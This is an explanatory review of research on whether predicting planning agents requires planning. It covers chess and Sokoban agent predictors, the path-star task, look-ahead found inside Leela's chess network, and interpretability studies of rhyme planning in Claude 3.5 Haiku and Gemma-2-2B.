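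A 2026 review, *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, cites a meta-analysis in which the lower region encoded reward errors whether the reward went to the observer or to someone else. However, the review describes this signal as updating observers' own estimates of what the options are worth. The same could be true in Suzuki and colleagues' task, where the other player's results told participants how often each symbol was rewarded. Learning about the symbols would then produce the shared signal even if participants weren't simulating the player.

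These studies are also better evidence about how people value options than about how they plan, because participants compared two payments or two symbols and didn't have to work out a sequence of future steps. Like a probe, a scan shows that activity carries information about a value, but not that the brain uses that information to make the prediction. Each point in the image also combines the activity of a great many neurons, so two processes can activate the same region through different mechanisms.

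The evidence makes it plausible that people use some of the same mental processes to make decisions and to predict other people's, with help from general knowledge about minds. The difference is in how they use the output. Gordon's chess players may work out their opponent's best attack exactly as they would their own, then use the result to choose a defence. Someone who found that calculation in a player's brain would have to trace its effect on her next move to tell whether she meant to carry out the attack or prevent it.

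## Experiments comparing predictors with and without planning

Researchers can build an artificial predictor with or without a planner, or give it a plan that another system has already made, and test how well it predicts agents in each case. They can't test people this way because they can't remove a person's ability to plan.

### Predicting agents in a box-pushing game

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box that gets stuck can make the level unsolvable. They trained four agents:

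- MuZero has a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action would lead to, and runs a tree search inside it before every move.
- Thinker also has a world model, but learns through training how to use it for planning.
- DRC has neither a world model nor a search procedure. It solves more levels when it can compute for longer before moving, so its developers argued that it had learned to plan in its activations.
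- IMPALA has no planner and shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a small network to predict the agent's next five actions from its current position and action. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. With 50,000 steps of training data, the network predicted MuZero's actions correctly 40% of the time. When it also received the sequence of actions that MuZero's search had visited most, its accuracy rose to 87%, even though MuZero searches again before every action and can depart from that sequence. Thinker's plans improved predictions of its actions about as much.

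The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions less. Both gains were moderate according to the paper, but Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's gain minimal in their slides. The activations may contain plans, or only describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from.

The jump from 40% to 87% is good evidence that predicting a planner well requires the result of its plan. It doesn't show that the predictor has to compute that result, because here the predictor was given it. Even without access to the plan, a larger network trained on more examples might exceed 40%, either by planning or by learning more patterns.

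Chung and colleagues also predicted DRC and IMPALA by simulation. They ran each agent's own decision rule for five steps inside a learned world model and gave the simulated sequence to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans, because the world model was almost exact. Simulating IMPALA involves no planning, because IMPALA picks each action without looking ahead and the simulation never compares outcomes with a goal. The simulation still represents future positions, as any forecast of five actions may need to, so finding future states represented inside a predictor is not enough to show that it plans.

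They then made the world model inaccurate in three ways. They shrank it (after which it sometimes showed a box passing through a wall), cancelled a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displayed the agent up to one step from its true position. Accuracy at predicting actions generally fell less for predictors that read the agent's plans than for predictors that relied on simulation. An agent with a faulty world model still tends to follow the plan it makes, so the plan remains informative. A simulated agent can end up in positions it never met in training, where it behaves differently from the real one. When the task was to predict whether the agent would step on a particular square, neither method was consistently more robust.

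### Human chess moves with and without search

Researchers have compared networks that imitate human chess moves with systems that add a search. Neither kind of predictor has access to the players' plans or can run their decision rule. Researchers usually measure *move-matching accuracy*, the percentage of positions in which the predictor's top-ranked move is the one the human played.

Search designed for winning predicts human moves poorly. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, and found that they matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Limiting the depth makes Stockfish weaker, but it didn't make it better at predicting weak players. Every version was most accurate for the strongest players tested, and one of the strongest versions was the best predictor of even fairly weak players. People's mistakes evidently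 differ from those of a program that calculates perfectly for a few moves and then stops.

The chess engine Leela correctly predicted at most 46% of human players' moves. Maia, which imitates human players without searching ahead, predicted between 50.8% and 52.9%, depending on the ratings of the players it had learned from. It was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small tree search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

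Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search can help if it stays close to the imitation network. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time and estimates how good each move is from the lines tried so far. At each position, the search next tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{N(a)+1},$$

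where $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of the move, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that Maia gives it, and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. After 50 lines, the predicted probability of a move is its share of the tries. If $c$ is very large, the predictions stay close to Maia's. If it is close to zero, the search concentrates on whichever move looks best.

The table shows the accuracy of Maia alone, Maia with search at the best setting of $c$, and Maia with search at the smallest $c$ tested (0.5), which gives the search the most weight. The last row uses a network that Jacob and colleagues trained on professional Go games.

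| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Best search setting | Search with $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

For the weakest chess players, the best setting added 0.2 percentage points, little more than the statistical error, and relying too heavily on the search lost 3.7 points. For the strongest, the best setting added 1.1 points, and relying too heavily on the search lost at most 0.8. Jacob and colleagues attributed this to stronger players planning more deeply and responding to smaller differences in value.

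Search probably hurts predictions of weak players because it credits them with calculations they don't make. A simplified version of the method shows how large the error can be. Suppose a predictor chooses its probabilities to maximize the expected value of the move, minus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far those probabilities depart from the imitation network's. Each move then gets a probability proportional to

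$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, suppose the winning sacrifice is worth 1, every other move is worth 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the imitation network gives a grandmaster a 10% chance of playing the sacrifice, the search raises this to 94%, a large improvement. If the network correctly gives a beginner a 2% chance, the same search raises it to 75%, and the average log loss on whether the beginner plays the sacrifice rises from 0.14 bits to about 2 bits.

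A larger $\lambda$ would limit the damage for beginners but lose some of the gain for grandmasters. The chess results fit this, because the best setting for players rated about 1900 relied more on the search than the best setting for the two weaker groups.

Maia's own playing strength also suggests that imitation misses some of what strong players do. When Maia plays the moves it predicts are most likely, the weakest versions beat the players they were trained on, apparently because averaging over many people removes their individual mistakes. The version trained on players rated about 1900 is clearly weaker than those players, except in bullet chess, where players have little time to plan. Adding a well-tuned search made the networks much stronger and more accurate. Jacob and colleagues also found that search helped more in games with longer time limits, as expected if search supplies calculations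 that the players were making.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players issue orders to their armies at the same time, so the value of an order depends on what the other players do. Jacob and colleagues studied the version without messages between players. Their program took up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitation network, looked one turn ahead, and searched for strategies that did well against one another without departing too far from human play.

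With a suitable penalty for departing from human play, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as high in games against copies of that network. Without the penalty, it played well but predicted people much less accurately. As in chess, its search-based predictions were better for strong players than for weak ones.

Unlike in chess and Go, search didn't clearly make the predictions more accurate than imitation alone. The search may have been too shallow, or the imitation network may already have learned most of what one turn of look-ahead could add. Two agents trained through self-play to win, rather than on human data, predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

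### Better imitation without more search

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, a transformer trained on records of human games to predict moves, thinking times and resignations. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts a human would think longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 rating points. The difference was much larger when Allie used no search or a fixed amount of search.

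Search improved Allie's move predictions much less. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared Allie with other predictors, including the paper's own network, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from human games.

| Predictor | Parameters | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 92 million in total | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
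| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

Search raised Allie's move-prediction accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and Maia-3 later beat Allie with search by 1.2 points without searching. A few critical moves can decide a game, so calculating better in those positions can make a player much stronger while barely changing average accuracy. The test games were also blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes, and search might have mattered more in slower games.

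Maia-3's design helps it represent how pieces relate across the board. It also receives the last seven positions, and Monroe and colleagues found that this history substantially improved its predictions. Earlier moves can reveal what a player is preparing, so a predictor can infer part of the plan from them instead of working it out from the current position. Maia-3's advantage over the earlier predictors grew with the players' ratings. This might be because it recognises finer patterns or because it plans in its activations, but we can't tell which from its accuracy.

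Information about the individual player can improve predictions more than search does. According to *Matilda* (2026), an earlier project improved Maia's predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points by adjusting it to particular players, but needed at least 5,000 games from each. A later method, Maia4All, needs only about 20. *Matilda* itself uses search, with Maia-3 to keep it human-like. Its Go experiments use a network from the KataGo project. According to *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025), that network predicts moves from the position, both players' ranks and the date of the match.

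No predictor could come close to 100% move accuracy on amateur games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes move accuracy for ignoring this variability. A correct prediction counts the same whether the predictor gave the move a probability of 40% or 90%, although the log loss would be very different. Jacob and colleagues measured log loss and found that search improved it in both chess and Go after they adjusted how they converted search results into probabilities.

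### What networks achieve without a built-in planner

In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to predict agents moving around small grid worlds, using records of each agent's earlier behaviour. Some of the agents chose their routes with value iteration, the planning method described earlier for inverse planning. The network had no built-in planner, but it learned to predict new agents' next steps and which object each would collect. It also learned to predict that an agent that hadn't seen an object move would head for the object's old location. But the grid worlds were small and the new agents were of the same general types as those in training, so learned patterns may have been enough to predict them.

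Chess provides a harder test. Ruoss and colleagues trained searchless networks on Stockfish's evaluations, and Monroe and colleagues compared the largest of these with a new network for Leela. The Leela network learned from games a program played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. It learned to predict how the search divided those positions among the possible moves, so it literally predicts a planner. Playing its top-ranked move without searching, it solved 93.5% of the 10,000 test puzzles. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues solved 94.2% but used about 56 times as much computation per move.

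Explicitly looking one move ahead still helped the Leela network, which solved 97.2% of the puzzles when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. The same step raised an older Leela network of similar size from 82.1% to 92.5%. The better network gained less, which is what would happen if it already accounted for more of each move's consequences, whether through patterns or calculation.

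These networks show that a predictor of planners can do very well without a search procedure around it. But their training data was unusually informative, because a planner had evaluated the options in every position, while most records of planners contain only the actions the planners took.

### A planning task that next-token training fails

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed the *path-star task* in 2024 to test whether a network that learns from finished plans learns to plan. Suppose two paths lead out from S:

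$$S \to A \to B \to G \qquad\text{and}\qquad S \to C \to D \to E.$$

The input lists the six arrows in random order, then gives S as the start and G as the goal. The correct output is S, A, B, G. The points' names change between examples, so the network can't memorize routes.

The only difficult step is choosing between A and C. One way to choose is to follow the arrows backwards from G, through B, to A. After the choice, each point has only one arrow leading out of it, so the network can finish the path by copying.

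During ordinary next-token training, the network receives the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one. When it predicts B, A is already in its input, so it only has to find the arrow that starts at A. It can then predict G by finding the arrow that starts at B. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

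A network that uses the shortcut and guesses the first step has a loss of 1 bit on A and almost none on B and G. Its top-ranked token is correct five times out of six on average. But when it generates the whole path, it takes the wrong branch half the time and follows it to E.

The shortcut also makes the difficult step harder to learn. Without it, the network would have to find B by looking for the point that leads to G, which would teach it part of the method for finding A. With the shortcut, tracing backwards helps only with the first step, and only once the network can complete the whole trace.

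Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, reproduced the failure on graphs with two paths of five points each. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used, and larger networks didn't help.

The network incurs a full bit of loss at the one point where planning matters, so it is not an example of predicting planners well without planning. The result does show that training can fail to find a plan even when finding it would reduce the loss and takes only a few simple steps. Christiano made a similar point with his encrypted game, but the solution there was believed to be infeasible to find, while a child could find this one.

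### Training a network to predict further ahead

In *multi-token prediction*, extra outputs predict later tokens at the same time as the next one. Huang and colleagues used these outputs only during training, and the trained network then generated one token at a time as usual. Predicting one additional token was enough to reach 100% on the same graphs with half a million training examples.

Huang and colleagues explained the improvement mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer and three-point paths. Take the graph $S \to A \to G$ with a second path $S \to C \to E$. The token two places after S is G, which is already in the input as the goal, so the additional output trains the first layer to retrieve G. The second layer can then identify the point with an arrow to G, which is A. In ordinary training, retrieving G has no benefit until the second layer can use it, and the second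 layer has no useful input until the first layer retrieves G. They also found this backward pattern of attention in a standard eight-layer network on larger graphs.

Removing the shortcut from the data also helps next-token training. In another task, the path could branch at every point, so copying the next arrow no longer worked. Next-token training began to succeed on this task and improved with more data and larger networks, although multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

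The benefit varied widely between tasks. In Countdown, where the network has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, training it to predict up to seven tokens at once raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. On logical formulas with three terms in each bracket, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. The networks trained on several tokens still produced one token at a time, so better planning must have improved their next-token choices. Ordinary training rewarded the same choices, but the networks it trained did not learn the computation that produces them.

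Look-ahead can also happen while the network runs. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to pause before selected tokens and feed its hidden states back into itself several times. Training pushes each of these states to predict one of the following tokens, and the network can use its predictions of later tokens to revise its prediction of the next one. Noci and colleagues illustrate the purpose with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later cell can hold only a 3, so the first must be a 1.

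The experiments compared this method with ordinary training and with a network given extra "pause" tokens, which add computation but are not trained as look-ahead.

| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (logic questions) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

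On the small Sudoku, the pause tokens accounted for about half of the improvement. They made no difference on the full-sized Sudoku, so the gain there is better evidence for look-ahead itself. Maze results improved only slightly, and even with look-ahead the network failed on nearly four fifths of the mazes.

### Learning from a record of the search

A record of a search includes the wrong turns that the finished path leaves out. *Depth-first search* moves from the current point to any neighbour it hasn't visited, and steps back when there is none. In the graph with two paths from S, its record might be S, C, D, E, D, C, S, A, B, G. Predicting this record doesn't require computing in advance which branch leads to G.

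Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with two layers can carry out depth-first search in this way. They also proved that deeper networks can add look-ahead before each step. For every $k \geq 3$, there is a network with $k$ layers and a horizon of

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. After some preparation in the early layers, each further layer doubles the distance covered by joining shorter routes, as in the reversed version of Bylander's midpoint idea. Three layers give a horizon of 2 steps, four give 3, and ten give 129. With four layers, the network could choose A over C immediately, because G is three steps from S.

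The formula describes networks that Ma and Sojoudi built by hand, and they did not show that training produces them. Their learning result covers only the two-layer network. They fixed its first layer and trained part of its second on search records from a single graph shape with shuffled labels. The network still learned to search random graphs that were not in its training data.

The network's success depends on the record containing every step. At each point, the network only has to identify an unvisited neighbour or the way back, and it compares alternative routes over many tokens of output. A network can therefore learn to predict a searcher's complete record without latent planning. The path-star network was trained only on finished routes, so it needed latent planning, which it failed to learn.

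## Look-ahead inside a chess network trained to predict a search

Researchers can't tell from chess scores whether a network plans in its activations, so they have examined the activations. Most of this work is on the network used by the engine Leela Chess Zero. That network suits the question unusually well because it learned to predict a planner's choices.

### How Leela's network learns

Leela plays by Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a network with two outputs. The *policy* gives every legal move a probability, and the *value* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses essentially the same formula to decide what to explore as Jacob and colleagues used with Maia, but with the policy's probabilities in place of Maia's. When the search stops, the engine plays the move it has visited most.

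Those visit counts, recorded in games that Leela plays against itself, also provide the training data. If move $a$ received a share $\pi(a)$ of the visits and the policy gives it the probability $p(a)$, training minimizes the *cross-entropy*

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

which is the policy's average log loss when it predicts where a randomly chosen visit went.

Suppose the policy gives the knight sacrifice a 10% probability, and the search then spends 93% of its visits on it. If we treat all the other moves as one, the cross-entropy is 3.10 bits. A policy that gave the sacrifice 93% would have a cross-entropy of 0.37 bits, the lowest possible. The search may need hundreds of visits to establish that the sacrifice works, while the network must predict the result in a single pass through its 15 layers.

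Training therefore runs in a loop. A more accurate policy directs the search to better lines, the search produces better visit counts, and the next network learns from those counts. The agent being predicted contains an earlier version of its own predictor and improves along with it, which doesn't happen when a network learns from finished human games. But the loop doesn't reward a network for influencing its future training data, because each update compares the policy with visit counts that already exist. Jenner and colleagues note that the network in the studies below learned entirely from searches guided by an earlier model.

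Leela is thus close to a direct test of whether training on a planner's choices produces planning. The data contain the search's conclusions but not its steps, so the network can't copy the reasoning. However, the policy and value outputs share the main body of the network. The value output is trained to predict who will win, so any look-ahead in the shared layers may result partly from that task.

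### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, without the search. It processes the board's 64 squares the way a language model processes tokens, so each square has its own activations in every layer. Its *attention heads*, which carry information between tokens in other transformers, carry it between squares. The policy computes a move's score from only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

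The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept those in which Leela gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave each of them at most 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small change to the board, such as an added pawn, that greatly lowered the probability Leela gave the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then patched the activations one square and one layer at a time and measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move.

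The rook's mate in the knight puzzle is the third move, counting both players' turns. Copying the activations at the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect at any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. The largest effect at those other squares averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%.

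The square that mattered most also changed from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, it was the altered square in the early layers, then h4, where the rook will land, and finally g6, where the knight lands now. We would expect this order if the network works out something about the rook move and then uses it to rate the knight move.

One attention head in the twelfth layer seems to make part of this connection. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes between them. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

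Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues tested this on puzzles whose winning lines continue beyond the third move. They stopped the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move from carrying information from its landing square to any square except the one it left. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

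Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move's landing square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The results of the experiment with the piece heads fit the definition of look-ahead and are probably the best evidence for it. A network that relied on patterns might also store something useful at h4, such as the fact that a rook can get there, but it is harder to see why it would depend on what the piece could do after arriving.

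The LessWrong forum post *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* disputes that Leela learned to search. One commenter questions whether there is a sharp line between pattern recognition and reasoning, since any departure from a pure lookup table reduces the knowledge a network stores. The commenter preferred to argue for a particular structure inside Leela rather than estimate how much of its play comes from reasoning.

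Jenner and colleagues did not work out the algorithm that the network uses. Their main limitation is that they followed only one line in each puzzle and never tested whether the network compares it with others, so their results establish look-ahead but not search. The landing square of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect, which is puzzling because any plan has to allow for that reply. They suggested that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter.

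### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most kinds of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on the pattern of captures. It was strong when the opponent had just captured the piece the player last moved and the player then moved to a different square. It was weak when the player moved to the square the opponent had just moved to.

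The head in the twelfth layer responded to the same patterns at different depths, with some exceptions. It carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third, and to a small extent from the seventh. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each depth.

The seventh move seems near the limit of what the network can represent. Patching its landing square had only a small effect, and a probe found it only slightly more often in the trained network than in a random one. The probes could also decode the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching didn't clearly show that the network uses them directly.

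Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternative lines of play, using puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and assigned high probability to one continuation of each line. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the square where the third move of one line lands often raised the probability of the first move of the other line, as expected if the network rates each first move partly by what it leads to.

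Under the definition used here, this would be a modest form of search, covering two lines of three moves each, whereas the search the network predicts visits hundreds of positions. The evidence is also thinner than for look-ahead along one line, because each group in the patching analysis contained only 36 to 111 puzzles. And since the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. The network may therefore process each line separately and compare them only at its output. The head in the twelfth layer did appear to carry information back along each line independently.

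Cruz acknowledged that the experiments can't determine whether the network truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### Solutions that the final layer discards

Finding look-ahead inside a network does not show that the look-ahead controls the network's output. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek examined this in the same Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They switched off the later layers and fed the activations from an earlier layer to the part of the network that produces move probabilities. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

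In many puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They applied filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

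An intermediate layer might have produced the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Probes could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

They also looked at 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the solution first. Cutting the single link in the twelfth-layer head removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. Look-ahead therefore helped produce at least some of the solutions that the network later discarded.

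Most of the discarding happens in the last computation of the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network discarded these moves because it had learned to prefer safe play, since its later layers gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. They tested this by steering the second-to-last layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

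Steering in random directions had much less effect, so the preference for safety does seem to suppress the solutions. But the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer without steering. Some of the improvement probably comes from making the network more aggressive, which helps because the winning moves in puzzles are so often aggressive. The 71.7% figure therefore does not measure how many plans steering recovered.

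Discarding a winning move can be a good prediction if the player being predicted would miss it, as the beginner misses the mate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every puzzle to check whether Leela had correctly predicted that the search would reject these moves. The table gives the average share of the search's visits that went to the solution and the network's cross-entropy at its last two layers, converted to bits.

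| Puzzles | Search visits to the solution | Loss at second-to-last layer | Loss at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 93.1% | 2.48 bits | 3.21 bits |
| Solved | 95.3% | 1.48 bits | 0.75 bits |

The search would have chosen the solution in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, so the network predicted the search's choice badly there. The final layer made those predictions worse but halved the loss on the solved puzzles. Part of this contrast is expected, because the final layer's answer determines which group a puzzle belongs to. But the final layer also helps in ordinary play. In a tournament among versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, compared with 1670 for the version that stopped one layer earlier. A preference for safety probably improves predictions in most positions and carries over to the rare ones where it is wrong.

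The network's look-ahead alone is not enough to predict its behaviour on the forgotten puzzles, because a rule of thumb in a later layer can outweigh the look-ahead's influence on the output. In the full engine, a search corrects most of the network's errors, but a predictor running without a search has no such correction. The search found the solution to 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions and to 99.1% with 2,048.

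### Planning in networks trained on rewards

Similar machinery can arise in a network that isn't trained to predict a planner. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards for solving levels. Both projects found planning inside their networks, and Sandmann and colleagues cite them as evidence that such circuits affect what a network does. These rewards depend on what the network's own actions achieve, while Leela's policy is scored on how well it matches a search. Finding look-ahead in a network's activations therefore doesn't show which kind of training produced it. The two kinds of training still overlap, because the search that Leela predicts also chooses moves to win.

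### What hard puzzles and chess do to the evidence

Jenner and colleagues' filters kept about one puzzle in 40, mostly because the smaller network could solve many of the others. Their results show that look-ahead occurs in Leela, but not how often the network uses it in ordinary positions, where rules of thumb may be enough. The filters also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17%.

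Another weakness of using a smaller network to remove the easy puzzles is that Leela can store far more patterns, since it has 109 million parameters and the smaller network has 390,000. Leela might therefore use patterns to solve a puzzle that defeats the smaller network. The filter makes look-ahead more likely, but the case for it has to rest on the patching and the attention heads.

Jenner and colleagues also warned that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a single reply can decide whether a sacrifice wins or loses. Leela's design also helps, because its input specifies which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn this part of the rules. Each future move also has an obvious place where the network can store it and researchers can look for it.

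Planning is harder to find in a language model because the network has no set position for a word planned for the end of a sentence, whereas Leela's network has one for every square on the board. Training text also usually contains only the word the writer chose, with nothing like the visit counts that Leela learns from.

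## Forward planning inside language models

A language model has no fixed place to store a future word, so researchers look for planning in sentences where a later word determines an earlier one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" probably ends with "an accountant", and the only reason to write "an" instead of the more common "a" is the noun that follows. Suppose a predictor gives "an" a probability of 20% because that is how often it appears in sentences of this kind. If the text continues with "an accountant", the loss on "an" is 2.3 bits. A predictor that has already predicted the noun might give "an" a probability of 90%, which reduces the loss to 0.15 bits.

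*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this example to define two parts of planning. In *forward planning*, a representation at an early position causes the model to output a particular word or concept later, as when a representation of "accountant" is active at the word "is" and causes the model to write "accountant" two words later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to output the words that prepare for that later word, such as the "an" before "accountant".

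Forward planning can occur without backward planning. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" whichever city came after it. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when both forward and backward planning are present. Only backward planning amounts to look-ahead, because it makes the future word affect the choice of the current one.

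The fact that a probe can predict a future word from a model's activations is not evidence that the model planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers from the activations at "4", although the model only has to add two each time. The same problem arises in poems. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second often ends in "night", so a probe might predict "night" from a representation of "fright" alone.

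### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million *features*. Each feature is inactive on most text and often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as rabbits. They traced which features contributed to an output, then checked the result by weakening or strengthening those features in the original model.

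Researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

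Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding one for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break. The model also planned backward over several words, since the "rabbit" features affected the middle of the line. They promoted the word "like" through features for comparisons, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that led to "habit".

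Lindsey and colleagues then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". These trials show that the model can write towards a word the researchers supply. The evidence that it plans a word without intervention comes from features that were already active, which the researchers found in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

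The paper also reports mostly successes, because the researchers chose their examples from the prompts for which their methods gave a satisfying account, about a quarter of those they tried. The model represented two possible endings at once, but this isn't enough to show search, because the experiment didn't establish that the model works out a line leading to each and compares them.

### Improvisation and planning in a small model

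Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

The researchers counted a feature as planning if it passed two tests. First, it had to favour a word that the model would write later. Second, subtracting it at an earlier position had to change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word from the text. No feature passed both tests on the couplet, and Gemma-2-2B produced a good rhyme by improvising. Features favouring "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion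 ("had to").

The same model did seem to plan when writing some computer programs. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second entry of each item. While the model was predicting a comma, a feature already favoured the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to specify the second entry (Python counts from 0). Subtracting the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

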